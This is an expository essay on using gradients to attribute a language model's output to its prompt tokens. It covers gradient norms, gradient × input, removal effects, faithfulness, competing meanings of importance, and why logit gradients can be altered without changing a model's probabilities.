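# Gradients as Measures of Feature Importance, and What Else Is Needed to Explain a Language Model's Output

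## Gradients, prompts and importance scores: the basic terms

Feature attribution methods give each part of a machine-learning model's input a numerical score for how much it mattered to the output. A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. Its input is the prompt, and the parts are usually words or fragments of words. Researchers often compute these scores from the gradient, the set of rates at which the output changes when the input changes very slightly. Colouring each word by its score turns the prompt into a heat map.

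A gradient has an exact mathematical definition. The first question is whether this makes any score built from it a valid measure of importance. If it does so only in part, the second question is what other information we need to explain the output. To answer either question clearly, we need some detail about how a language model turns a prompt into an output.

### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

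A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes Meta's open-source attribution library, gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer may break into "_sp" and "ending". The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. The model stores a vector for each entry, called the token's embedding, whose values it learned in training. A prompt of T tokens therefore enters the network as T vectors, x₁ to x_T, each with d dimensions.

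The network's layers then mix and transform these vectors until there is a single vector y at the last position that serves to predict the next token. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, write the chain compactly:

y = f(x₁, …, x_T),  z = Wy,  p = softmax(z)

The matrix W has one row per vocabulary entry, so z holds one raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Logits can be any size and any sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

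pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. A reply of a hundred tokens therefore takes a hundred predictions, each with its own set of logits.

### One backward pass

A gradient of this kind needs a single output number to start from. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods, stress that a set of input scores can explain only one number at a time, so for a longer output the analyst has to repeat the exercise at every step. Suppose the prompt is "Can you stop the dog from" and the chosen number S is the logit of "barking". The gradient of S with respect to the embedding of token t is the vector

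gₜ = (∂S/∂xₜ₁, …, ∂S/∂xₜd)

Each entry of gₜ is the rate at which S changes as one coordinate of the embedding changes and everything else stays fixed. If the embedding changes by a very small vector δ, S changes by approximately the dot product gₜ · δ.

The derivative is with respect to the embedding rather than the token because, as Miglani and colleagues point out, looking up a token in a table is not a differentiable operation. A token such as "dog" can't be changed by a tiny amount, but its embedding can, and the network will process the changed vector like any other, even though no text could have produced it.

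Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network, computes the gradient. The program first runs an ordinary forward pass from the prompt to S and stores the intermediate values. It then runs a backward pass from S to the input, one layer at a time. At each layer, it uses the chain rule of calculus to find the rates of change of S with respect to the layer's inputs. It does this by multiplying the rates of change of S with respect to the layer's outputs by the rates of change of those outputs with respect to the inputs. The backward pass ends at the embeddings of all the tokens, so a single pass gives gₜ for every token in the prompt.

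The saving in computation depends on choosing a single output number. Liu and colleagues note that the full Jacobian for a token, a table of the rates for every coordinate of y, takes d backward passes, and d is in the thousands for a large model.

### Reducing a vector to a score

After the backward pass, each token has a vector of d rates, but a heat map needs one number per token. There are two common ways to reduce the vector to one number.

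The gradient norm is the length of the vector. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give it with the ordinary Euclidean length, known as the L2 norm:

‖gₜ‖₂ = √(gₜ₁² + … + gₜd²)

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, instead add up the absolute values of the entries, which is the L1 norm, and *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) includes both versions. With the Euclidean norm, ε‖gₜ‖₂ is the largest change in S that moving the embedding a tiny distance ε can cause, and it occurs when the move points along the gradient. Some researchers, including Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, also divide each norm by the sum of the norms over all tokens, so that the scores for a prompt add up to one. This makes prompts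 easier to compare but hides the overall scale, because a prompt whose gradients are all tiny can produce the same heat map as one whose gradients are large.

Gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself:

gₜ · xₜ = gₜ₁xₜ₁ + … + gₜdxₜd

This score depends on both the token's embedding and the gradient at that point. It can be positive or negative, so it can mark a token as counting for or against the chosen output. A gradient norm is never negative and so can't make this distinction, which is partly why Yin and Neubig left gradient norms out of their user study.

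The two scores can disagree about which token comes first. Take a prompt of two tokens, "Dogs often", with two-dimensional embeddings a = (1.5, 1) for "Dogs" and b = (0.2, 0.1) for "often", and let the logit of "bark" be

S = 2a₁ + a₂ + 3b₁ + 4b₂

The numbers are invented, and the formula is far simpler than a real network. S equals 5, and the coefficients give the gradients.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm (L2) | Gradient × input |
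|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1.5, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 4 |
| often | (0.2, 0.1) | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 |

"Often" ranks first by gradient norm, since moving its embedding by 0.01 can shift the logit by 0.05, compared with about 0.022 for "Dogs". "Dogs" ranks first by gradient × input, which assigns it 4 of the logit's 5 points. Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The norm measures sensitivity, or how fast the output responds to a small change, while the product roughly estimates contribution, the share of the output to credit to the token. If the embedding of "often" were (−0.2, −0.1), its gradient norm would still be 5, but its product would be −1.

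### Removal as a third kind of score

A more literal way to find out whether a token mattered is to take it away and run the model again. The removal effect is the difference

S(full prompt) − S(prompt without token t)

A token can be removed in several ways. Bastings and Filippova describe setting its embedding to zeros or, as a variant, leaving the word out. The library of Miglani and colleagues lets the user supply a replacement. In their example, the user changes the city in a prompt that begins "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer" to Seattle. The sentence stays natural, and the score reflects the choice of Palm Coast over Seattle. The library also lets the user treat a phrase or a whole sentence as one feature, because removing "Palm" and keeping "Coast" would leave the name of a place that does not exist.

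In the "Dogs often" example, zeroing the embeddings gives removal effects of 4 and 1, exactly the gradient × input scores. They match because the formula is a weighted sum with no constant term. In a language model, the slopes change as the input changes, so the scores may not match the removal effects. Yin and Neubig accordingly describe gradient methods as approximating a change that erasure measures directly.

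### Where the practice came from

Gradient explanations are older than large language models. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues used gradients to explain why a classifier gave a particular answer for a particular case. Most methods at the time ranked features only for a dataset as a whole. For a two-class problem, they defined the "explanation vector" as the gradient of the predicted class probability at the case in question. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the entry's magnitude shows how strong the effect would be.

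In one demonstration, Baehrens and colleagues used four measurements from each of 150 iris flowers and a classifier that separated *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The classifier labeled each flower by its nearest known examples and had no usable gradient, so they fitted a smooth imitation of it and differentiated the imitation. The resulting explanation vectors distinguished *Iris setosa* by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have missed this difference. They also noted that the method has a weakness, because the explanation vector is zero where the probability is flat.

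Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers, and later papers on text adopted their justification. They began with a linear model, in which the score of a class is w · I + b for an image I. They argued that the size of each weight in this model gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute value of the gradient across the colour channels and called the result a saliency map.

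They then used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition competition. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had never been told where the objects were. So the maps clearly carried information about the image's content. The reasoning from the linear model to the deep one is weaker than it may look, however, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere, while the slope computed for a deep network holds only near one input.

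Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the method to word embeddings and ran into this difficulty. They trained three recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In "I hate the movie", the word "hate" had a high score in all three. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's high scores were on the second clause, and the first clause received almost nothing. Yet this network correctly classified the sentence as very negative and the second clause on its own as positive, so the first clause must have driven the classification despite its low scores. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate each word's contribution and may not work well in highly non-linear cases.

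The method still spread, in large part because it takes little computation. Bastings and Filippova count n + 1 forward passes to measure the removal effect of every token in a prompt of n tokens, so a prompt of a thousand tokens needs 1,001 runs of the model. The gradient needs one forward pass and one backward pass whatever the prompt's length, and they add that the code for it can be a single line. *ABLE* (2026), which characterises language models by their attribution scores on multiple-choice questions, still uses gradient × input as its default partly because it needs only one forward-backward pass per sample. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method, multiplying gradients by values inside the network, to see which words in a prompt pushed a model towards the label HIGH over LOW. It presents the resulting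 maps as an illustration, not a statistical test, which seems appropriate.

Gradient methods need little computation, but they require access to the model's weights, as Miglani and colleagues note. Removal requires only the ability to run the model on altered prompts. Outsiders who can reach a commercial model only through its maker's interface can therefore usually use removal but not gradients.

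### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heat map can look right but misrepresent the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

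An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, since sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but none of the highlights would describe how the model reached its answer. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. By that standard, the competition result of Simonyan and colleagues is evidence that saliency maps find objects, but little evidence about whether they describe how the network classified the picture.

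Expectations can affect how people read importance scores. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, gives an invented example in which the six tokens of "The cat sat on the mat" score 0.02, 0.35, 0.15, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.12. The commentary names "cat" and "mat" as the most influential, but the 0.40 belongs to the second "the", and "mat" scores only 0.12. The mistake is harmless here, but "mat" is the word a reader would expect to matter, and the same notes later warn that a plausible picture is not necessarily a correct one.

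Gradient scores are computed directly from the model, but that doesn't guarantee they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg treat every heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more, which needs to be tested, for instance by deleting the words with the highest scores. They doubt that any method will pass such tests for all inputs, and propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the tests used instead rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

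## Is the gradient a valid importance measure by definition?

The claim that gradient scores are valid by definition rests on a short argument:

1. The gradient with respect to a feature is, by definition, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes very slightly.
2. A feature's importance is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes very slightly.
3. So the gradient measures the feature's importance.

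The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise about the gradient follows from calculus and holds whenever the derivative exists at the given input. The premise about importance equates an everyday word with a mathematical quantity, and we can't use calculus to determine whether the two match.

Writers often assert this second premise in passing. Connectome Interpreter's *Saliency*, a documentation page for software that models the fruit fly brain, introduces saliency as a way to find which parts of a stimulus mattered most, then states that the importance of an input "is simply the gradient". *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe* (2025) applies saliency maps to a network that estimates cosmological parameters from images. The paper introduces its three methods as ways to calculate each pixel's contribution, defines the saliency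 map as the gradient, treats pixels with large values as important, and then describes the map as capturing local sensitivity. Within a few lines, it uses contribution, importance and sensitivity as names for the same quantity.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) starts from the same definition but argues that plain gradients are unsuitable for explaining each feature's effect on an individual prediction, because by definition they measure sensitivity. In its regression example, three features have linear effects, and the gradient gave each a score close to one at every data point, regardless of the feature's value. Both sides accept the definition of a gradient, so the dispute is about what importance means.

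### The case for a rate of change

The best argument for treating importance as a rate of change begins with linear models. Madsen and colleagues note that the gradient of such a model is its weights, which they call "clearly a valid explanation". Apart from a possible constant, the weights describe the whole model. If a feature has a weight of 2, raising it by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, and raising it by 100 raises the output by 200, so the effect of a tiny change is enough to work out the effect of a large one.

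A rate of change also matches one ordinary use of "important". Simonyan and colleagues offered a second interpretation of their saliency maps, in which the derivative shows which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most. Someone who wants to alter an output, or who worries about small input errors, would reasonably call those pixels important. Weather forecasters use gradients in a similar way. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) compares saliency to adjoint sensitivity, a technique that traces how a single forecast quantity depends on the initial conditions. If a small temperature error in one place would disturb the forecast far more than the same error elsewhere, that place matters to the forecaster, even if its temperature is normal.

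A language model is not linear, so this argument needs some guarantee that the slope at one point predicts what happens nearby. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, offer one. They take a model f, an input x and one feature j, and ask whether the output is sensitive to that feature within a radius δ. If eⱼ is the direction in which only feature j changes, the quantity that matters is the largest change inside the radius:

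D = max |f(x + αeⱼ) − f(x)|, for |α| ≤ δ

They count a model as insensitive if D ≤ δε/2 and as sensitive if D > δε, where ε is a threshold slope that the analyst chooses. They prove that for every ε there is a radius δ at which a test based only on the gradient classifies all such models correctly (Proposition 3.5). They also prove that methods whose scores must add up to the output's difference from a baseline may do no better than random guessing at this task.

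The proof in their appendix uses the definition of a derivative. Once α is small enough, the change in the output is very close to the gradient times α. How small α must be depends on the model, because functions differ in how far they stay close to their tangents. However, the proposition fixes a single radius for a whole class of models, and the proof does not show that one radius works for all of them.

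For some classes of functions, no radius makes the gradient a reliable test of sensitivity. At x = 0, f(x) = 0 and f(x) = Cx² both have a gradient of 0, so no test that uses only the gradient can tell them apart. The constant function is insensitive because it never changes, but the curve rises by Cδ² within a radius of δ. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, a curve with C = 200 rises by 0.02, which is twice the threshold of 0.01, so it counts as sensitive. A smaller radius doesn't help, because the class also contains steeper curves.

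The result does hold if we limit how sharply the models can bend. Suppose that, near x, every model in the class has a second derivative along feature j of at most M in absolute value. The change in the output then differs from the gradient times α by at most Mα²/2. For any radius up to ε/(2M), every insensitive model has a gradient of at most 3ε/4 in absolute value and every sensitive model has a larger one, so a threshold of 3ε/4 separates them. The same threshold works for any single model once the radius is small enough for that model, but we can't tell how small that is from the gradient alone.

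Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the radius matters in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the gradient predicted if the output would rise or fall, and if it would vary unusually much. The gradient did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but failed in many other cases. On the image datasets it was close to guessing. They suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for the gradient at one point to describe how the output changes nearby.

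Even if its proof had no gap, the proposition would not establish that importance is a rate of change. The task it describes is to detect sensitivity, so a perfect result shows that the gradient measures sensitivity well in a small neighbourhood. It does not show whether sensitivity is what people mean by importance.

### Weight and contribution in a linear model

Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, agree that gradients "unequivocally" show sensitivity by definition, but deny that sensitivity is the same as importance. They also report experiments in which gradients did not always identify the features behind a model's prediction.

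Experiments of this kind cannot settle the question on their own. To show that the gradient missed an important feature, Yasin and colleagues need another way to identify important features, and anyone who defines importance as a rate of change can reject that standard. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) has a similar difficulty. In a picture of a camera, most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside the camera, even in a copy with some of the picture's content removed. The paper concludes from this and other images that gradients often fail to highlight the relevant pixels. But a classifier can be sensitive to the background, and the expectation that the camera should stand out comes partly from the human viewer.

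The argument is clearer for linear models, because we can see exactly what they do. In a model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, feature j has the weight wⱼ, which is also the gradient, and adds wⱼxⱼ to the output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats both as natural ways to score features, with the weights as a global attribution and the products as a local one. In the "Dogs often" example, which was also linear, the two scores ranked different words first. So we can't use linear models to show that the gradient is the right measure of importance, because they support the product equally well.

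*BALANCE* (2023) uses a linear model to trace an anomaly in a performance indicator to its causes. It scores each feature by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value during the anomaly and its typical value in normal periods. The paper rejects the weight alone as a score because high sensitivity does not indicate a high contribution to the anomaly. A feature with a large weight that stayed at its normal level therefore scores zero, which is sensible because it can't explain why the indicator jumped. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) gives the same formula, wⱼ(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ), as the standard definition of contribution in a linear model, where x̃ is the baseline input.

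*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) also points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. A ranking by sensitivity can therefore depend on the units in which the analyst records the data. Suppose that a loan model adds 0.0001 points for each dollar of income and 0.5 points for each year in the applicant's current job. The gradients are 0.0001 and 0.5, so years in the job ranks first. If the analyst records income in units of $10,000, its gradient becomes 1 and income ranks first, although every prediction stays the same. For an applicant who earns $40,000 and has two years in the job, the contributions, measured from zero, are 4 points for income and 1 for years in the job in both versions. The problem is milder for the tokens of a prompt, because their embeddings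 all use the same coordinates.

One objection to gradient × input, mentioned by Madsen and colleagues, is that the input is not part of the model, so multiplying by it may make an explanation less faithful. This objection has some force when the question is about the model in general. But someone who asks why a model gave this output to this prompt is asking about both the model and the prompt, so an answer that ignores the prompt's values would be incomplete.

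Weights can also be misleading when features are correlated, as Madsen and colleagues note in the same survey. If two features have equal values throughout the data, the models 3x₁ and −7x₁ + 10x₂ make identical predictions on that data, but their gradients are (3, 0) and (−7, 10). Both gradients are accurate, because the models would behave differently on an input where the two features had different values. But they are a poor guide to how much each feature matters for the inputs the models actually receive.

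The conflict between the two measures extends to neural networks. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) describes two intuitive notions of importance. Under the local notion, the scores for a piecewise linear model depend only on the weights in use around the input, as a gradient does. Under the global notion, the scores add up to the output. The paper proves that no saliency map can satisfy both, and proposes scoring the network's internal neurons as well as its inputs.

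### Four meanings of importance

People who ask which words mattered may have something other than sensitivity or contribution in mind. They may want to know whether the output depended on a word, or whether the word would have produced it alone. These questions add two further meanings to sensitivity and contribution:

- Necessity means that the output disappears when the word goes and the rest of the prompt stays.
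- Sufficiency means that the word produces the output when the rest of the prompt is absent.

The removal effect is a numerical version of necessity.

A model with only two words is enough to separate all four meanings. Let a be 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let b do the same for the second word. Suppose that a classifier marks a film review as positive, with an output of 1, if it contains "superb" or "wonderful" or both. Another classifier gives an output of 1 only if a review contains both "not" and "bad". The formulas and their gradients are

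OR: f = a + b − ab,  ∂f/∂a = 1 − b,  ∂f/∂b = 1 − a

AND: f = ab,  ∂f/∂a = b,  ∂f/∂b = a

Both classifiers output 1 when both words are present and 0 when neither is. The two words have identical roles in each formula, so if their contributions must add up to the difference of 1, an even split gives each word 0.5.

| Question about either word when both are present | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: what is the gradient at (1, 1)? | 0 | 1 |
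| Contribution: what is its share of the rise from 0 to 1? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Necessity: does the output fall to 0 without it? | No | Yes |
| Sufficiency: does it give an output of 1 alone? | Yes | No |

For the OR classifier, a heat map of gradients would leave both "superb" and "wonderful" blank, although the review counts as positive only because of them. For the AND classifier, each word scores 1, so the scores add up to 2 for an output of 1. Multiplying the gradients by the inputs gives the same scores, because both inputs equal 1.

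It's tempting to blame the zeros on the tiny size of the change. Some zero gradients do have this cause, as when a function has levelled off after rising, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and is then flat. The OR classifier fails for another reason. With b fixed, its formula is a straight line in a, so the slope for a tiny change is also the slope for the whole step from present to absent. The gradient therefore equals the removal effect of a single word exactly:

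OR: f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0

AND: f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 0 = 1

Deleting "superb" leaves the output unchanged, matching the gradient of zero, because "wonderful" is still there. The output falls only if the analyst removes both words. Both methods miss this because they change one word at a time, so a larger change to that word would not help. A cross-derivative, the rate at which one word's slope changes with the other word, detects the dependence. It is −1 for OR and 1 for AND.

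*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) argues that removing features one at a time better explains the role of each feature in isolation. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, better captures the effect of several features together. The paper therefore suggests that different methods will suit different tasks.

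The gradient's meaning also depends on where we calculate it. When both words are absent, the gradient for either word is 1 in the OR classifier and 0 in the AND classifier. This matches sufficiency, because adding one word to an empty review is enough to produce an output of 1 under OR but not under AND. So in this small model, the gradient measures necessity at the full prompt and sufficiency at the empty one.

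The exact matches depend on the formulas, however, because the four combinations of present and absent words do not determine how the function behaves between them. If we add 5a(1 − a) to the OR formula, the output for every real combination of words stays the same, since the extra term is zero when a is 0 or 1. Yet the gradient for the first word, with both words present, changes from 0 to −5. A heat map would now mark "superb" as counting strongly against a positive review, although adding the word never lowers the score. The same can happen in a language model, which also has outputs for embeddings that no text could produce.

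### Importance as a family of questions

A defender of gradients can accept all of this and drop the premise that importance is a rate of change. They can argue instead that "importance" covers several related questions, and that the gradient is a valid answer to one of them. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* similarly states that there is no unique way to define an important feature.

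Its example is the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slope is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, so X₁ is more important if importance means sensitivity. But sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so the output's whole value comes from the X₂ term. How much an input contributes also depends on the baseline we choose. If X₂ is also 0 in the baseline, it contributes nothing to the difference, because its term was already 1 there. If X₂ is π/2 in the baseline, where the cosine is 0, it contributes the full 1.

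*Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) distinguishes between which feature change would cause the steepest immediate change in the output and how much a model relies on a feature to classify samples correctly. The second question concerns many inputs at once. A network's output can respond strongly to a feature even if its overall accuracy doesn't depend on that feature.

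This reply is correct and preserves a real use for gradients, but it gives up the original claim. The gradient measures sensitivity by definition, but this implies nothing about contribution, necessity or sufficiency. An analyst who wants to use a gradient score as evidence of any of these has to show separately that the score agrees with it for the model and prompt in question.

Defining "importance" as the rate of change would save the original wording and make the argument sound, but readers are likely to infer more from the conclusion than it supports. Under this definition, "superb" and "wonderful" are both unimportant to the OR classifier. A reader who takes "unimportant" in its ordinary sense would wrongly conclude that the review would still count as positive with both words removed.

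We therefore have to choose the question before the method. Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and argue that once the task is precise, running the model many times can answer it better than many attribution methods. This can take a lot of computation. In one example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model with a limited slope responds to small changes in ten features. Calculating a gradient takes far less computation and can help us decide which larger changes to test. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests using it this way, for instance by strengthening a low-pressure system that the gradient highlights and checking whether the predicted wind speeds rise, as we would expect from physics.

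The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Gradient Saliency* lists as a limitation that the method shows local gradient information and "not causal importance". This is slightly too strong, because the gradient does describe the effect of one intervention on the network, a tiny change to a token's embedding. But people who write prompts can only add, delete, reorder or replace words, and their questions are usually about those changes. A gradient near zero supports the claim that a very small change to a token's embedding would barely affect the chosen output number, but not the claim that the token played no part in the output.

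## Which output the gradient explains

So far, we have mostly explained the logit of one token. We can also explain the token's probability, its lead over another token, all the next-token probabilities, or a complete generated text. These explanations can differ even in the direction of an effect.

The earlier vocabulary of three tokens had logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose that increasing one coordinate of an embedding raises the three logits at rates of 3, 4 and 1. The first token's probability falls slightly, even though the gradient of its logit is 3, because the second token's logit rises faster.

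### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove that the gradient of a single logit can be almost anything without affecting the model's probabilities. Take a classifier with logits f₁(x), …, f_C(x) and add the same function g(x) to all of them. The new probability of class i is

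exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = e^g exp(fᵢ) / (e^g Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)) = pᵢ

The factor e^g cancels at every input, a property known as the shift-invariance of softmax. The two classifiers therefore have the same probabilities, and the same gradients of those probabilities, everywhere. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any function, we can give logit i any gradient v at a chosen input x₀ by setting g(x) = (v − ∇fᵢ(x₀)) · x.

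Suppose a model has two classes, a single input number x, and logits f₁ = x and f₂ = 0. At x = 0, each class has a probability of 0.5, and the gradient of p₁ is p₁(1 − p₁) = 0.25. Adding 5x to both logits makes them 6x and 5x, which raises the gradient of the first logit from 1 to 6 but leaves the probabilities and their gradients unchanged.

| Added to both logits | Gradient of f₁ | Gradient of p₁ | Gradient of log p₁ | Gradient of f₁ − f₂ |
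|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5x | 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −3x | −2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last row, a heat map of logit gradients would mark x as counting against class 1, even though raising x makes class 1 more probable.

A language model could contain such a shift. Its logits are z = Wy, so we can add the shift by giving y one extra coordinate equal to g and W one extra column of ones. The altered model would have the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. The shift can also change the measured effect of removing part of the prompt if the output is a single logit, because g can differ between the full prompt and the shortened one. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that tests which delete pixels measure the change in probability or accuracy, not the change in a logit.

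In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a widely used image classifier. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They computed heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. The maps based on logits moved to the top-left corner, whether the object to locate was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the maps based on probabilities stayed in place. Further training would not remove the added term, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, which the term does not change.

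Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could use this method to discredit a published model's explanations without changing its answers. They also think a similar shift could arise by accident in training. Their example shows that a model can give correct outputs even when its logit gradients aren't meaningful. Because they inserted the shift by hand, it doesn't show that this happens by accident in training.

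### Why logit gradients look orderly anyway

If logit gradients can be almost anything, it is odd that they so often highlight recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that they describe a second model, which is implicit in the classifier's logits. We can define a joint density over inputs and classes as

p(x, i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal to 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, log p(x | i) is fᵢ(x) plus a constant, so ∇fᵢ points towards inputs that are more typical of class i under this density. Adding g to every logit changes which inputs count as typical, but not which class is most likely for a given input.

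They hypothesised that gradients look orderly when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images in each class. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a second network with score matching, which brings the implicit density closer to the data, and a third with a term that moves it further away. They trained a fourth with a penalty on large gradients.

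They checked the densities by generating images that raised each network's logits and giving them to an independent classifier. It recognised 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% from the score-matched one, 80% from the one with penalised gradients and only 16% from the one whose density they had pushed away from the data. They then used the gradients to choose the least relevant pixels, replaced these with the image's average pixel value and measured accuracy. As hypothesised, accuracy fell least for the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks and most for the one whose density had been pushed away from the data.

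In another version of the pixel test, they used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to replace in the images given to the ordinary network. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the pixels unimportant to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. This suggests that scores based on logit gradients partly reflect what the images contain, and not only how a particular model classifies them, which complicates using them to explain that model.

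The evidence for the density explanation itself is less complete. Penalising large gradients makes a network smoother, which could improve its heat maps for other reasons. Srinivas and Fleuret say they don't know why ordinary training would bring the implicit density close to the data. Their experiments used only images, and it's unclear how well the idea applies to prompts, since real tokens are isolated points in embedding space.

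### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

The logarithm of a token's probability is log p_c = z_c − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating it gives

∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σᵢ pᵢ∇zᵢ

∇p_c = p_c ∇log p_c

The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the gradient of the token's own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. In the opening example, this is 3 − (0.67 × 3 + 0.24 × 4 + 0.09 × 1), or about −0.06, which is why the first token's probability falls. If every logit rose at the same rate, the difference would be zero, however large that rate was.

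Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally prefer probabilities to logits. One reason is that the usual training loss for a correct answer c is −log p_c, which can be calculated from that answer's probability alone but not from its logit alone, because the loss also depends on all the other logits.

However, the gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the model is confident. With two classes and a logit difference of 10, the more likely class has a probability of about 0.99995, and its gradient is only about 0.000045 times that of the logit difference. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest that logits may work better for methods affected by vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, while methods that combine gradients from several inputs along a path can use probabilities.

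They also tried log-probabilities and, with few exceptions, found no noticeable difference from probabilities. For a given prompt and output token, the two gradients differ only by the factor p_c, which is the same for every input feature, so they rank the features the same way. In their illustration, the choice did matter for RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients along a path. Because p_c changes along the path, the two versions weight the points differently.

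Log-probabilities seem the better default for explaining a next-token prediction. They don't change when the same constant is added to every logit, and they can be summed over a longer text. But their gradients shrink as p_c approaches 1, so the analyst should report the scale of the scores as well as the heat map. Srinivas and Fleuret add that even the gradient of the loss can change greatly if someone adds a tiny, rapidly oscillating term to the loss.

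### Why this token and not that one

The log-probability gradient can also be written as a weighted average of comparisons:

∇log p_c = Σᵢ pᵢ∇(z_c − zᵢ)

Each term compares the chosen token with one alternative. Yin and Neubig propose looking at a single comparison at a time. They call the token to explain the target, t, and the alternative the foil, f, and compute the contrastive gradient ∇(z_t − z_f). Any function added to all the logits cancels:

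∇[(z_t + g) − (z_f + g)] = ∇(z_t − z_f)

The difference z_t − z_f also equals log(p_t/p_f), so the model's probabilities determine it completely.

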